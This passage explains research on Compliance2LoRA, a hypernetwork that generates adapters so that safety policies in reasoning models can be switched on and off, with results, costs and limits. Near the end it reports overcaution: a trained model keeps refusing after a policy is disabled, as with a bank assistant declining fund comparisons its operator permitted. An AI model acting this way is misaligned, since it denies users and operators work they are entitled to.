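To make the training data, the language model answers each harmful request four times: with all the policies in its prompt, with all except the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. The researchers then remove the policies from the prompt and train the hypernetwork to produce adapters that make the model give the same replies. Next, they run a round of DPO in which the preferred reply is the one that fits the mask. If the privacy policy is switched off, for example, that is the reply the model wrote without that policy.

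The researchers tested the method on two reasoning models, with eight policies on subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. The table shows the percentage of safe replies with every policy switched on, and the average number of tokens per request for the 7B model.

| Method | Safe replies (1.5B) | Safe replies (7B) | Tokens per request (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 80.0 | not given |
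| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 | 2,082 |
| Separately trained models | 84.5 | 97.0 | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1 | 97.6 | 577 |

Compliance2LoRA used 72% fewer tokens than the prompt and needed one trained system instead of 256. Caching would reduce the cost saving over a prompt, because the policies are the part of the prompt that stays the same and so can be cached.

The method is less precise at switching policies off. Disabling the privacy and sexual-content policies in the 7B model made it reason about those subjects less often, as intended. The misinformation policy stayed on, but the number of replies in which the model reasoned about misinformation rose from 266 to 359. In the 1.5B model, the same change lowered that number from 173 to 138. Separately trained models also had side effects of this kind, some of them larger.

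Switching off a policy also doesn't fully restore the original behaviour. After the first stage of training, the 7B model gave safe replies to 90.9% of harmful requests even when the policy for that type of harm was off, compared with 80.0% for the original model. This is good for safety, but a bank's assistant for licensed advisers might keep declining to compare funds after the bank had switched off the rule against it. The main measures were safe replies and the policies mentioned in the reasoning, which would not detect over-refusal.

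Pathmanathan and Huang tested only policies from the hypernetwork's training data. They had some success with new combinations of those policies, but an entirely new rule would probably require more training data. A bank with three optional rules has only eight combinations, so it could train an ordinary adapter for each one for about $1,000, at the assumed $130 a run. The hypernetwork makes more sense for a company with dozens of customers who each want different rules. That company would still have to test every combination it offered, because a generated adapter can get a boundary wrong, as a trained one can.
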